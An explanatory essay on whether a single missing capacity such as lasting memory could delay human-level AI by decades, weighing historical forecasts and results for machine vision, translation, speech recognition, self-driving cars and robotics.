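# Could one missing cognitive subsystem delay human-level AI by decades?

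## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true?

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches a capable adult across all cognitive tasks. A human mind sees, hears, plans, remembers and steers a body. If a machine needs all of these capacities, a single one that nobody knows how to build could delay AGI, much as machine vision stayed unsolved for about half a century. Some researchers, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks in his 2019 essay *AGI Has Been Delayed*, expect at least one missing capacity to take decades. Others, including Khoja and Hiscott (2025) in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect all the missing capacities to be built within years.

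Suppose a law firm uses an AI system that drafts contracts as well as its senior lawyers do. On Monday, a partner explains why the firm never accepts a certain indemnity clause, and the system produces an excellent new draft without it. On Tuesday, in a new session, the system includes the clause again. No firm would keep a junior lawyer who did this, but the software is working as designed. Its developers adjust its internal numbers during training and then freeze them. After release, according to Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an opinion piece from October 2026, nothing the system encounters in use becomes part of it. The system lacks continual learning, which is the ability to acquire lasting new knowledge and skills from experience after training without losing old ones.

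The law firm example is invented, but the gap can be measured. For *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had three leading systems play Earthborne Rangers, a game obscure enough that they had probably not memorised it. They had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and they could take notes. Epoch AI guessed that they began better than many human novices would, but over as many as 30 playthroughs their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives out of 21 that an expert human reached.

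That was in July. By October, according to Epoch AI's updated results page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading systems achieved two or three more. These gains come from written notes and from the summaries that replace older text when a session grows too long. So "cannot retain anything" is too strong for a system that can keep notes, though it still describes the underlying frozen system.

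### Some terms

Deep learning has been the dominant method in AI since 2012. Developers set up a network of many layers of simple numerical units, feed it large amounts of data, and adjust the strengths of the connections (the "weights") until its outputs are close to the ones they want. They don't write the rules the network uses to distinguish, for example, cats from dogs.

A large language model is a deep-learning system that developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The systems in the board-game test are large language models. While working, such a model can use any text in its context window, which is the text it can process at one time. A lesson held there can therefore last until the end of a session, but no longer.

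Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Because compute can be bought, we can estimate the cost and, very roughly, the date of closing a gap that more compute would close, but we can't estimate either for a gap that requires a new idea.

A subsystem is a component of a mind that supplies one broad capacity, such as vision, motor control or long-term memory, however it is built. A machine's memory need not resemble a brain's, so a notebook and a search tool would count if they did everything that human memory does. A missing subsystem is one that human-level AI is said to need and that no known method supplies at human level. Many weaknesses don't meet this definition, including any that a company could fix by spending more. Khoja and Hiscott suspect, for instance,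 that the big companies' models handled sound poorly in 2025 because the companies had other priorities.

### The argument

Set out in full, the case for a long delay has five premises.

1. Human-level AI needs every one of a set of subsystems.
2. At least one of them is unsolved.
3. Progress on the others does not bring it along.
4. Hard subsystems have taken decades.
5. AI that lacks the subsystem can neither work around it nor greatly speed the search for it.

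Therefore human-level AI could be decades away, perhaps fifty years, however good everything else becomes.

The requirement that every subsystem be present has a simple mathematical form. If T₁, T₂, … Tₙ are the dates at which the n subsystems reach human level, human-level AI arrives at the latest of them:

T = max(T₁, T₂, … Tₙ)

In this formula, T does not depend on average progress. Nine subsystems can be finished, or a hundred times better than they need to be, without changing T. Some people who expect human-level AI soon accept this point. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components, and one of its co-authors, Khoja, expects success within a few years. However, the formula assumes that strength in one subsystem cannot make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats this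 as an open choice in how to score a system, with an adjustable parameter that ranges from a plain average, where strengths compensate fully for weaknesses, towards scores that penalize any imbalance.

A problem that is unsolved today may be solved soon, so a large gap in current AI does not by itself imply a long delay. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), holds that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Yet in the same conversation, which Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises, he calls the tendency of networks to lose old knowledge when they learn something new "totally curable".

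The premise that progress elsewhere does not help is false if the same training runs that improve mathematics and coding also improve memory or vision. Evidence from the board game is mixed so far. In July, Epoch AI found that newer models started from higher scores than models from a year earlier but were no better at learning from practice, as the premise implies. By October, the gains from practice had risen from about zero to between two and five objectives, and Epoch AI had observed that more capable models took better notes. This is some evidence against the premise, but its strength depends on whether better note-taking is a step towards lasting memory or only a better way of working without it.

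"Hard subsystems have taken decades" supports a forecast of long delay only if the subsystem missing now resembles the slow cases. Vision and driving are famous partly because they were slow. Capacities that researchers once thought missing and then supplied in three years don't become examples in arguments about delay. The remaining delay also depends on when work began. If a problem takes fifty years and researchers took it up thirty years ago, twenty years remain, so a capacity could be as hard as vision was and still not delay human-level AI by fifty years from today.

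The last premise has two parts, and the argument needs both: workarounds must fall short, and AI must not greatly speed up the research on the missing subsystem. A workaround uses a capacity the system has to do the job of one it lacks, such as written notes in place of memory. If workarounds are good enough, the subsystem may stay missing for a century without delaying human-level AI much. Even if they aren't, AI might shorten the wait by doing part of the research. The history of machine vision has no precedent for such help, because no computer in 1970 could read the literature and propose an experiment.

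### How strong is the conclusion?

Strictly, the delay is the time between the arrival of the second-to-last subsystem and the arrival of the last. If the other subsystems are here or nearly here, the delay starts roughly now, so a fifty-year delay means that human-level AI arrives in about 2076 or later because one subsystem was missing. People who say this "could" happen may mean any of three things.

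The claim may mean only that a delay of decades is possible. One precedent is enough to support that, provided nobody has proved that the missing subsystem must come sooner. Machine vision is such a precedent, and hardly anyone in the debate denies that a long delay is possible. Khoja's forecast is aggressive, with a 50% chance that a system will score above 95% on his and his co-authors' test of human-level AI by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Even so, it leaves 20% for every later date and for never. But showing that a long delay is possible establishes little, because a fifty-year delay is possible for nearly any technology that does not exist yet.

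People who make this claim may mean that a delay of decades is probable enough to plan for. That threshold depends on what the planning costs and what it would save, but one in ten is a reasonable working figure. A pension fund or an education ministry would want to know about a one-in-ten chance that people remain indispensable for two more generations. A precedent can't establish that probability. Estimating it requires knowing what fraction of the capacities that machines once lacked, including the ones that came quickly, took fifty years. It also requires some reason to think that the present gap belongs with the slow ones.

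Or they may mean that a fifty-year delay is the likeliest outcome, with a probability above one half. Now every premise has to be close to certain, because the argument needs them all. Suppose somebody gives each premise an 80% chance, granted the ones before it. The chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. To get the product up to one half, each premise would need about 87%. To get it to one in ten, 63% each would do. And these figures flatter the conclusion, because the premises together show only that the wait will be long. The chance that a long wait turns out to be at least fifty years is a further factor, and it is less than one. (A war over chip factories or a strict treaty could also delay human-level AI, but that would be a different argument.) Evidence for this version has to concern the particular subsystem: that the known approaches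 to it have stalled, that workarounds stop improving well short of human level, that AI assistance leaves the pace of research about where it was.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing "possible" with "likeliest". A single weak premise seriously weakens the case that a decades-long delay is the likeliest outcome, but not the case that it is possible. The history of machine vision proves that such a delay is possible, which is far from enough to show that it is likeliest.

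### Delay to what?

The claim depends on how human-level AI is defined, since a missing subsystem that rules out AGI on one definition may be no obstacle on another. The word AGI has become a poor guide. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, Musser describes how its meaning has slipped. That same month, as Mondaq's *Special Edition* recounts, OpenAI's Greg Brockman welcomed listeners to the AGI era while conceding that the term is a "gray, fuzzy thing", and three days later Jensen Huang of Nvidia declared that AGI had already arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) uses a stricter definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, who ask for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It concludes that the systems they tested in 2025 fail, because the definition requires parity across the whole range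 of abilities and the systems' memory fell far short. Those systems were older than the one Brockman was presenting.

Four goals cover most of what people mean by human-level AI. The answers in the table are judgements, and the ones about memory are open to dispute.

| Goal | Does a missing sense of touch block it? | Does a missing lasting memory block it? |
|---|---|---|
| All human work, including physical work | Yes | Very likely |
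| All cognitive work | Perhaps not | Likely, since some jobs take months to learn |
| Most office work | No | Unclear; good notes may be enough |
| AI research alone | No | Unclear |

Touch shows most plainly how doing all human work differs from doing all cognitive work. A nurse feeling for a vein needs it, as does an electrician working behind a panel he can't see into, so no machine without it will do all human work. But an accountant or someone who designs and tests AI software could do nearly the whole job without it. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave touch and motor skill out of their definition because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that makes human labour obsolete, including physical tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to definitions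 built on "cognitive tasks" because they seem to exclude things like locomotion, which people also do with their brains. On that view, doing all cognitive work is somewhat closer to doing all human work, and it again requires solving the robotics problems.

Any missing subsystem would block the goal of automating all tasks, but not the goal of automating most tasks, because a system can skip the tasks that need what it lacks. For example, a model that forgets each client overnight could still process invoices and check spreadsheets. So someone can expect machines to take over most office work within a few years and human-level AI to take until 2080, without contradiction.

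AI research is the narrowest of the goals, and automating it would directly help reach the others, unlike automating office work. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Recursive AI" for a system that could do all of AI research and development without people, and they say it may come before or after AGI. If it came before, while some subsystem was still missing, it would add a large workforce to the search for that subsystem. Anyone who predicts a fifty-year wait for human-level AI therefore has to either predict a long wait for automated AI research too or explain why all that extra research would not find the missing subsystem.

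## How did forecasts for machine vision and speech turn out?

The case for a long delay draws on history, especially machine vision, which people usually describe as unsolved for half a century. Measuring a delay requires knowing when somebody expected success and when it came. For vision, translation and speech, both dates are less certain than people usually suggest.

### What the founders expected

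Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, made the best-known forecast. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates the sentence to 1960, so Simon's deadline was 1980. Many accounts, including RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020), date it instead to 1965, the year of Simon's book *The shape of automation for men and management*, which would make the deadline 1985.

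Simon's essay is more careful than its famous sentence. He distinguished what machines would be able to do from what it would be economical to have them do, and he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work such as handling rough, irregular surroundings. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes another passage from the essay, in which Simon credits people with flexible senses and hands, and with legs that take them where they are needed. He was roughly right about which work machines would take over last, but badly wrong about the date, because he thought machines would be technically capable of this work too. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, which took forty.

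Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, allowed more time. In *Computation* (1967), he wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A much bolder forecast often attributed to him comes from *Life* magazine, where Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article. It claimed that the Stanford robot Shakey, which could barely navigate straight corridors, could travel about the moon for months, and it called Alan Turing "Ronald".

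The founders weren't typical of their field, either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reproduces, 27% expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42%, the largest group, correctly expected it to take more than 50. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer in which no single component has an easily described job. This describes modern neural networks fairly well, although in 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from brain-like networks for a decade or two. People remember the bold forecasts that failed, so the field as a whole looks more foolish than it was.

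### What MIT planned for the summer of 1966

At the 1961 panel where Shannon spoke, Minsky offered a bet about vision. He thought the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if properly programmed, and could eventually read handwriting too. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than a 704. Pierce lived to see machines read print, though not on a 704. By 1976 the Kurzweil Reading Machine was reading ordinary printed pages aloud to blind people. Reading print is a visual skill that machines acquired fairly early, but people rarely mention it when discussing how long vision took.

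In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) proposed that summer workers at an MIT laboratory build "a significant part of a visual system". Jayatilaka (2023), in *The summer vision project*, describes the plan as more ambitious than that, with the goal of solving most of the open problems in computer vision in the summer of 1966.

The programs were to divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the shape and surface of each region, and finally name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. For July, Papert wanted the programs to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that didn't overlap, with faces of uniform colour or texture, against a plain background. For August, he wanted them to handle busier surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and after that "objects like tools, cups, etc."

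Papert gave no date for human-level sight, so it would be unfair to say he missed it by fifty years. He did set a date for naming cups and tools, which turned out to be far harder than the July goal. By the end of 1970, MIT had a system that could copy a stack of plain blocks using a camera and a robot arm. Programs that could name everyday objects in ordinary photographs took another four decades.

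A scene of plain blocks leaves out most of the problem of machine vision. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, had already reported in *Fortune* the view of two MIT researchers, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, that people face a constant welter of data and must pick out the patterns that matter to what they are doing. A table of blocks presents no such welter, because nearly every line in the picture is the edge of a flat face. A program can therefore work out the objects from how the lines meet at corners. In a kitchen, these rules fail because shadows, creases and the print on a cereal box also make lines.

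Researchers next tried giving the programs more knowledge. An internal MIT paper of the 1970s, *knowledge for seeing*, attributes the poor performance of vision programs mainly to how little knowledge they could use. But somebody had to write that knowledge down, and each new kind of scene needed more of it. By the 1990s and 2000s, programmers usually chose what to measure in a picture, such as the direction of the edges in each small patch, and a statistical program learned which measurements went with which objects. This worked well for finding faces, and cameras soon had it built in, but it worked much less well for objects as varied as chairs.

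Neural networks offered a way to learn the measurements as well. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks counts three times that researchers abandoned them between the 1950s and 2006. He saw some of this himself, having joined Stanford's "Hand-Eye" group in 1977 to work on computer vision. For most of that time, the networks needed far more labelled pictures and computing power than anyone had.

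### ImageNet and the 2012 result

ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published in 2009, is a large collection of photographs from the web with labels that people have checked. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the programs then had to label photographs they had never processed. Since a photograph of a desk may also show a mug and a keyboard, a program could make five guesses for each picture. The usual measure was the top-5 error:

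top-5 error = pictures whose correct label is not among the five guesses ÷ all pictures

The winner's error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest was about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a deep neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed measurements. Most of the field switched to neural networks within about two years.

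The first claim of human-level vision also came from the contest. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on the categories, labelled 1,500 test pictures and got 5.1% wrong. In February 2015 a team at Microsoft Research reported a network with an error rate of 4.94%, and in December the same group reached 3.57%.

The February result was really a tie. With 1,500 pictures, the standard error of Karpathy's score is

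√(0.051 × 0.949 / 1500) ≈ 0.6 percentage points

so chance alone could have moved it by about one point either way. The December result is a clear win over Karpathy, but Karpathy is one person. A second volunteer, who labelled 258 pictures, got about 12% of them wrong, and the 2013 winner had already done slightly better than that. Choosing a different human moves the date by two years, before anyone has asked whether the test measures sight.

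### Why this was not human-level sight

Outscoring people on ImageNet mostly doesn't show that a program sees as well as they do. ImageNet's categories include about 120 breeds of dog. A person who can't tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier loses points to a program that can, even though he sees at once that the dog is behind the sofa and chewing a shoe. The contest scored only the choice of a label from a fixed list, for photographs much like the ones in training.

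In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a set of pictures of household objects at odd angles and in odd places, such as a chair lying on its back. Leading ImageNet programs were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on it than on ImageNet. People find such pictures slightly unusual but still recognise the objects.

Today's large language models can describe a photograph in fluent detail. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they see, using 388 questions built from tasks in children's textbooks and tests of visual development. The 22 types of question cover telling similar shapes apart, following lines, understanding solid objects and spotting visual patterns. Two experts checked that each answer was unambiguous and depended more on looking at the picture than on prior knowledge. Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test.

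| | Score on BabyVision, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Adults | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% |

The averages hide large differences between skills. Gemini scored 83.3% on one kind of line-following task and 13.2% on another. Adults scored 100% at counting the blocks in a drawing of a stack where some blocks were hidden, while the best model scored 20.5%. With results this uneven, it is rather hard to say whether such a system has vision.

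Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children of four ages, with 20 children in each group. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points lower than the six-year-olds. This comparison is much less reliable than the one with adults, which used the full test. All the children came from a single school population, and a 20-point gap on a 20-question test is a difference of four questions.

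Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn pictures into words too early. In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. A person follows each line with a finger, but Gemini described a line's route in sentences, switched lines at a crossing and sent two of the three items to the wrong bins. If words were the whole problem, systems that answer by drawing should do better, but the three image generators in the study solved none of the mazes. This is only mild evidence against the explanation, because the image generators are different systems and were scored by a different method.

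Within one family of open models, the largest scored 22.2% and the smallest 14.6%, with a dip in between. Chen and colleagues conclude that better basic vision may need new designs or training methods, not just larger models, but four sizes of one family are weak evidence for that. All the systems in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do much better. The January scores still show that machines did not have human-level sight, in the ordinary sense, more than ten years after the ImageNet result.

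### Translation and speech

Optimism about machine translation came earlier. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the organisers had picked sentences that suited it. Léon Dostert of Georgetown predicted that in five years, perhaps three, machines would translate several languages in important fields.

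Nine years later, Shannon judged that machine translations were poor and had frequent errors, but were perhaps good enough to give a reader the general idea. He suspected that first-rate translation would need some notion of what the text means. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, concluded that no machine had yet translated general scientific text and that none was likely to soon. Its chairman was Pierce, who had asked Minsky how long he would have to wait. According to Muehlhauser, drawing on a standard AI textbook, the government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation.

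Half a century later, neural networks revived the field. In 2018 Microsoft claimed that its system matched professional translators on Chinese-to-English news. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk soon objected that Microsoft's judges had compared sentences one at a time. When the three researchers showed whole documents to professional translators, they clearly preferred the human versions, partly because a machine that works sentence by sentence can translate the same name in two ways on one page.

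One forecast for speech recognition came true on time. In 1971 the US defence research agency set a five-year target of building a system that understood connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and made few errors. Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in 1976. This was possible because users could say only sentences that fitted a small fixed grammar, so the program had few possible words to consider at each point.

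Ordinary conversation took much longer. Researchers measure it by word error rate, which compares a transcript with a carefully checked reference:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the reference

The standard speech recognition test used recordings of American telephone calls. Some were between strangers discussing a set topic, and others were between friends and relatives, who mumble and interrupt more. In October 2016, Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity. The final version of its paper reported an error rate of 5.8% on the calls between strangers, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers, and 11.0% on the calls between friends and relatives, compared with 11.3% for the transcribers.

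IBM disputed the human figures. In 2017 its researchers had several transcribers work on the same recordings, with extra checking, and used the best one as the human baseline. That person's error rate was 5.1% on the strangers' calls and 6.8% on the family calls. By IBM's standard, Microsoft's system had made about 60% more errors than a careful human on the family calls. Microsoft reached 5.1% on the strangers' calls that August, but IBM's best system was still at 10.3% on the family calls. Both companies had measured real people, and neither baseline is obviously right. A busy transcriber is a fair comparison for someone buying transcripts, while a careful one is better for testing what human hearing can do.

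### The delay depends on the standard

The table counts each delay from the date by which somebody first expected success.

| Task and first forecast | Standard | Year met | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision: summer 1966 | Plain blocks on a plain background | About 1970 | 4 years |
| Vision: summer 1966 | ImageNet, five guesses, one practised person's error | 2015 | 49 years |
| Vision: summer 1966 | Adult level on basic visual skills | Not met by January 2026 | Over 59 years |
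| Translation: 1959 at the latest | A reader gets the general idea | By 1963 | 4 years or less |
| Translation: 1959 at the latest | Professional level on separate news sentences | 2018, disputed | 59 years |
| Speech: 1976 | 1,000 words, fixed grammar | 1976 | None |
| Speech: 1976 | Careful transcriber's level, strangers' phone calls | 2017 | 41 years |

The half-century usually quoted for vision comes from the ImageNet row. Using the blocks instead would give a shorter delay, and using BabyVision would give a longer one. The strict standard is the relevant one for human-level AI, since a capable adult can count a stack of blocks. By that standard, vision has taken about sixty years so far, longer than the usual figure, and isn't finished. But machines were useful well before they met it, reading print and finding faces decades before they came close to an adult's eyesight.

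Early demonstrations were a poor guide to how soon more advanced abilities would follow. Machine vision took about 45 years to get from plain blocks to ImageNet. Translation took 55 years to get from rough output to the disputed claim of human parity, and speech recognition took 41 years to get from Harpy to telephone conversations. An AI system that shows a simple form of lasting memory today could likewise be decades away from human memory.

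Vision, speech and translation aren't three independent cases, though, because all three reached their claims of human parity through deep learning, between 2015 and 2018. For forecasting, they are closer to one long wait than to three. The fact that the same method worked for all three also counts against the premise that progress on one subsystem doesn't lead to progress on the others.

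## How did forecasts for robot hands, walking and driving turn out?

Researchers can test sight and hearing with photographs and recordings, where a wrong answer harms nobody. A machine that drives, walks or handles objects has to act on what it perceives, and its mistakes can cause damage. Driving is the best documented of these skills, with dated forecasts, public races and crash data from hundreds of millions of miles.

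### The DARPA races

Brooks was in the audience in 1987 when Ernst Dickmanns, a German engineer, announced that his vehicle had driven itself along an empty autobahn outside Munich at 90 km/h. Seventeen years later, DARPA, the US defence research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross the Mojave Desert with nobody on board.

| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best result |
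|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 150 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | About 7 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | 6 hours 53 minutes |
| November 2007 | About 55 miles of streets with traffic | 11 | 6 | Just over 4 hours |

The 2004 distances come from MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007), and the 2005 result comes from DARPA's *Grand Challenge* page. Stanford won in 2005, and all but one of the finalists got further than the best vehicle in 2004. In 2007 the vehicles had to merge, pass, park and handle intersections in moving traffic. Carnegie Mellon's Boss finished first, and DARPA took the six finishers as proof that cars could drive themselves in cities.

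Driverless cars looked close after the longest distance driven in DARPA's desert races rose from 7 miles to 132 in nineteen months. DARPA's 2007 race was still easier than ordinary driving, because it took place on a closed air base with no pedestrians or cyclists, and a vehicle had to succeed only once.

### The deadlines of 2015 to 2020

Elon Musk said in 2015 that Teslas would have complete autonomy by 2017. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 he said people would be able to sleep in their Teslas in about two years. In April 2019 he told investors that in 2020 there would be a million cars on the road that could drive without anyone paying attention. Brooks replied, correctly, that no Tesla taxis would be carrying the public without a safety driver at the end of 2020.

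Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a driving licence. By 2019 he was saying that they would join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". People often repeat this as a forecast of when cars will be able to drive themselves. A reader of Brooks's essay found the longer version, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and then a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks answered that Urmson clearly meant Level 5, the industry's term for a car that can drive anywhere, in any conditions, without human help. Urmson's words fit the reader's interpretation better, since "phase-in" describes adoption.

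His nearer forecasts had mixed results. He expected small deployments within five years, and Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. He also expected tens of thousands of vehicles within five years. Waymo's entire fleet was 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, more than seven years after his forecast, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

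### Driving in late 2026

Waymo is well ahead of its American competitors. In September it offered public service in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It completed about 1.53 million rides in California alone that month, about 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of state regulator figures in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

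Within its territory, it has a much better crash record than people do. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for people driving in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The human figure includes a correction for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, about 32% of the total. Without that correction the reduction would be

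1 − 0.67 ÷ (3.77 × 0.68) ≈ 74%

so the advantage doesn't depend on it.

Independent researchers mostly agree with Waymo's account of its own safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined almost 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that Waymo's rate of crashes that a person would normally report to the police was 68% below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes 81% below. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported, and they relied on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. Insurance claims show a similar difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of 25.3 million miles that found 92%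 fewer injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people in the newest cars.

The size of the advantage is less certain than its existence. In San Francisco, the insurers' researchers found only 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different kinds of crash and different years, and Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Deaths are too rare to help much in estimating the advantage. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American rate as 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had three or four fatal crashes over the whole distance Waymo has driven.

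These comparisons also leave out freeways, as Collision Repair Mag notes of the insurers' study. Waymo has had some of its worst trouble on freeways. It suspended freeway rides in May 2026 over problems around construction zones and resumed them at the end of July. In November California barred its cars from freeways after several entered active construction zones, and the company then stopped freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, describes two recalls that followed. One concerned cars that entered closed lanes and kept going. The other came after a car obeyed a police officer's directions, something briefly blocked the officer, and the car had a collision.

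Waymo's cars have also had trouble with floods and school buses. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow down without stopping when approaching standing water on a fast road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. American regulators are investigating whether a software update failed to stop cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

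People also still help the cars. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, complained in October 2025 that companies had moved the human driver out of sight more than they had removed the driver. The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino 'response agents' for help* reports that Waymo's safety chief told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that remote staff give guidance but never drive. In the third quarter of 2026, the California cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times, according to Hubbard. That is about four stops per 100 rides, or one every 206 miles over 33.3 million miles. A human taxi driver would probably need help less often, but the cars still do nearly all of the driving themselves.

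### Does slow progress in driving mean slow progress to AGI?

Brooks argues that an AI with human-level abilities ought to be able to drive a car, since ordinary people can. Human-level AI therefore can't arrive before self-driving does:

T(AGI) ≥ T(driving)

This is the earlier formula for AGI's arrival date, applied to a single subsystem. Using Urmson's 30 to 50 years for driving, Brooks got 2049 to 2069 as the earliest dates for AGI. He considered driving a very low bound, so he expected AGI much later and had begun to give 2300 as his date in talks.

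The inequality holds if AGI has to include driving, though whether an intelligence needs to control a body at all is a separate dispute about definitions. The date Brooks put into it has much weaker support. Urmson's range described how long driverless cars would take to spread, and a technology can work for decades before most people use it. Waymo needed regulators' approval to enter Sacramento and San Diego, and it has to buy and maintain every car, while a new AI model that runs in data centres can reach millions of users within days.

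Another reply is that driving demands extreme reliability. Americans drive roughly 70 to 90 million miles for each fatal crash. A system could drive better than most people in ordinary conditions and still be unfit for release because it makes a serious mistake once in a million miles. Brooks himself told a Tesla enthusiast that rare cases, rather than average performance, were delaying deployment. But this reply only partly defends early forecasts of AGI. People are that reliable, even tired and mediocre drivers, so a machine that matches a capable adult has to be that reliable too. The reply does show that slow deployment is poor evidence about when a machine acquires the basic skill.

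How much the bound still matters depends on what "able to drive" means. By the early 2020s, machines could take paying passengers around a large city with nobody at the wheel, and if that counts, the bound no longer implies any delay. Brooks's argument still applies if the standard is Level 5, since no such car exists. His view that driving is only a very low bound is harder to defend, because it assumes that driving is among the easier parts of human intelligence. Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement have been harder for machines than formal reasoning, suggests that driving may be among the last parts machines master.

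Brooks also expected cities to change their roads before cars could drive themselves. So far Waymo's cars have driven themselves on ordinary streets, although Quartz (2026) notes that they use only urban roads the company has already mapped.

### Hands and legs

Robots have worked in factories since 1961, when General Motors installed an arm called Unimate to lift hot metal castings. It repeated stored movements and could not detect a misplaced part. In 1973, researchers in Edinburgh demonstrated a robot named Freddy that used cameras and force sensors to pick the parts of a toy car out of a heap and assemble them. Neither machine led quickly to a robot that could clear a kitchen table.

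Walking robots improved more slowly at first. Honda began its research in 1986 with a two-legged machine that took about five seconds per step, and by 2000 its humanoid ASIMO could walk smoothly across flat floors. Engineers had worked out by hand how these robots should shift their weight, and the robots could not cope with uneven ground.

In June 2015, DARPA held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in California, where 23 teams each had an hour to get a robot through eight tasks from a simulated disaster. The robots had to drive a vehicle, climb out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble, climb stairs and complete a surprise task. Human operators directed them over a radio link that DARPA deliberately made unreliable. Three teams completed every task. The winning robot, from the Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds. It had wheels at its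 knees and rolled whenever it could. Many other robots fell over, some while opening the door.

Machine learning then improved robot walking much as it had improved computer vision. Researchers let a simulated robot fall millions of times under varying conditions, then copied the resulting controller into a real one, rather than writing out the rules of balance themselves. In 2022 a team at ETH Zurich reported that a four-legged robot trained this way had hiked up a Swiss mountain path and back without falling, in about the time posted for human hikers. Walking on two legs is harder. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and six finished. The winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes, with human runners beside it and three battery changes.

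Robot hands have improved less. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube. A conventional program chose the moves, and the hand only had to carry them out without dropping the cube. It succeeded in 60% of attempts on moderately scrambled cubes and 20% on the hardest ones.

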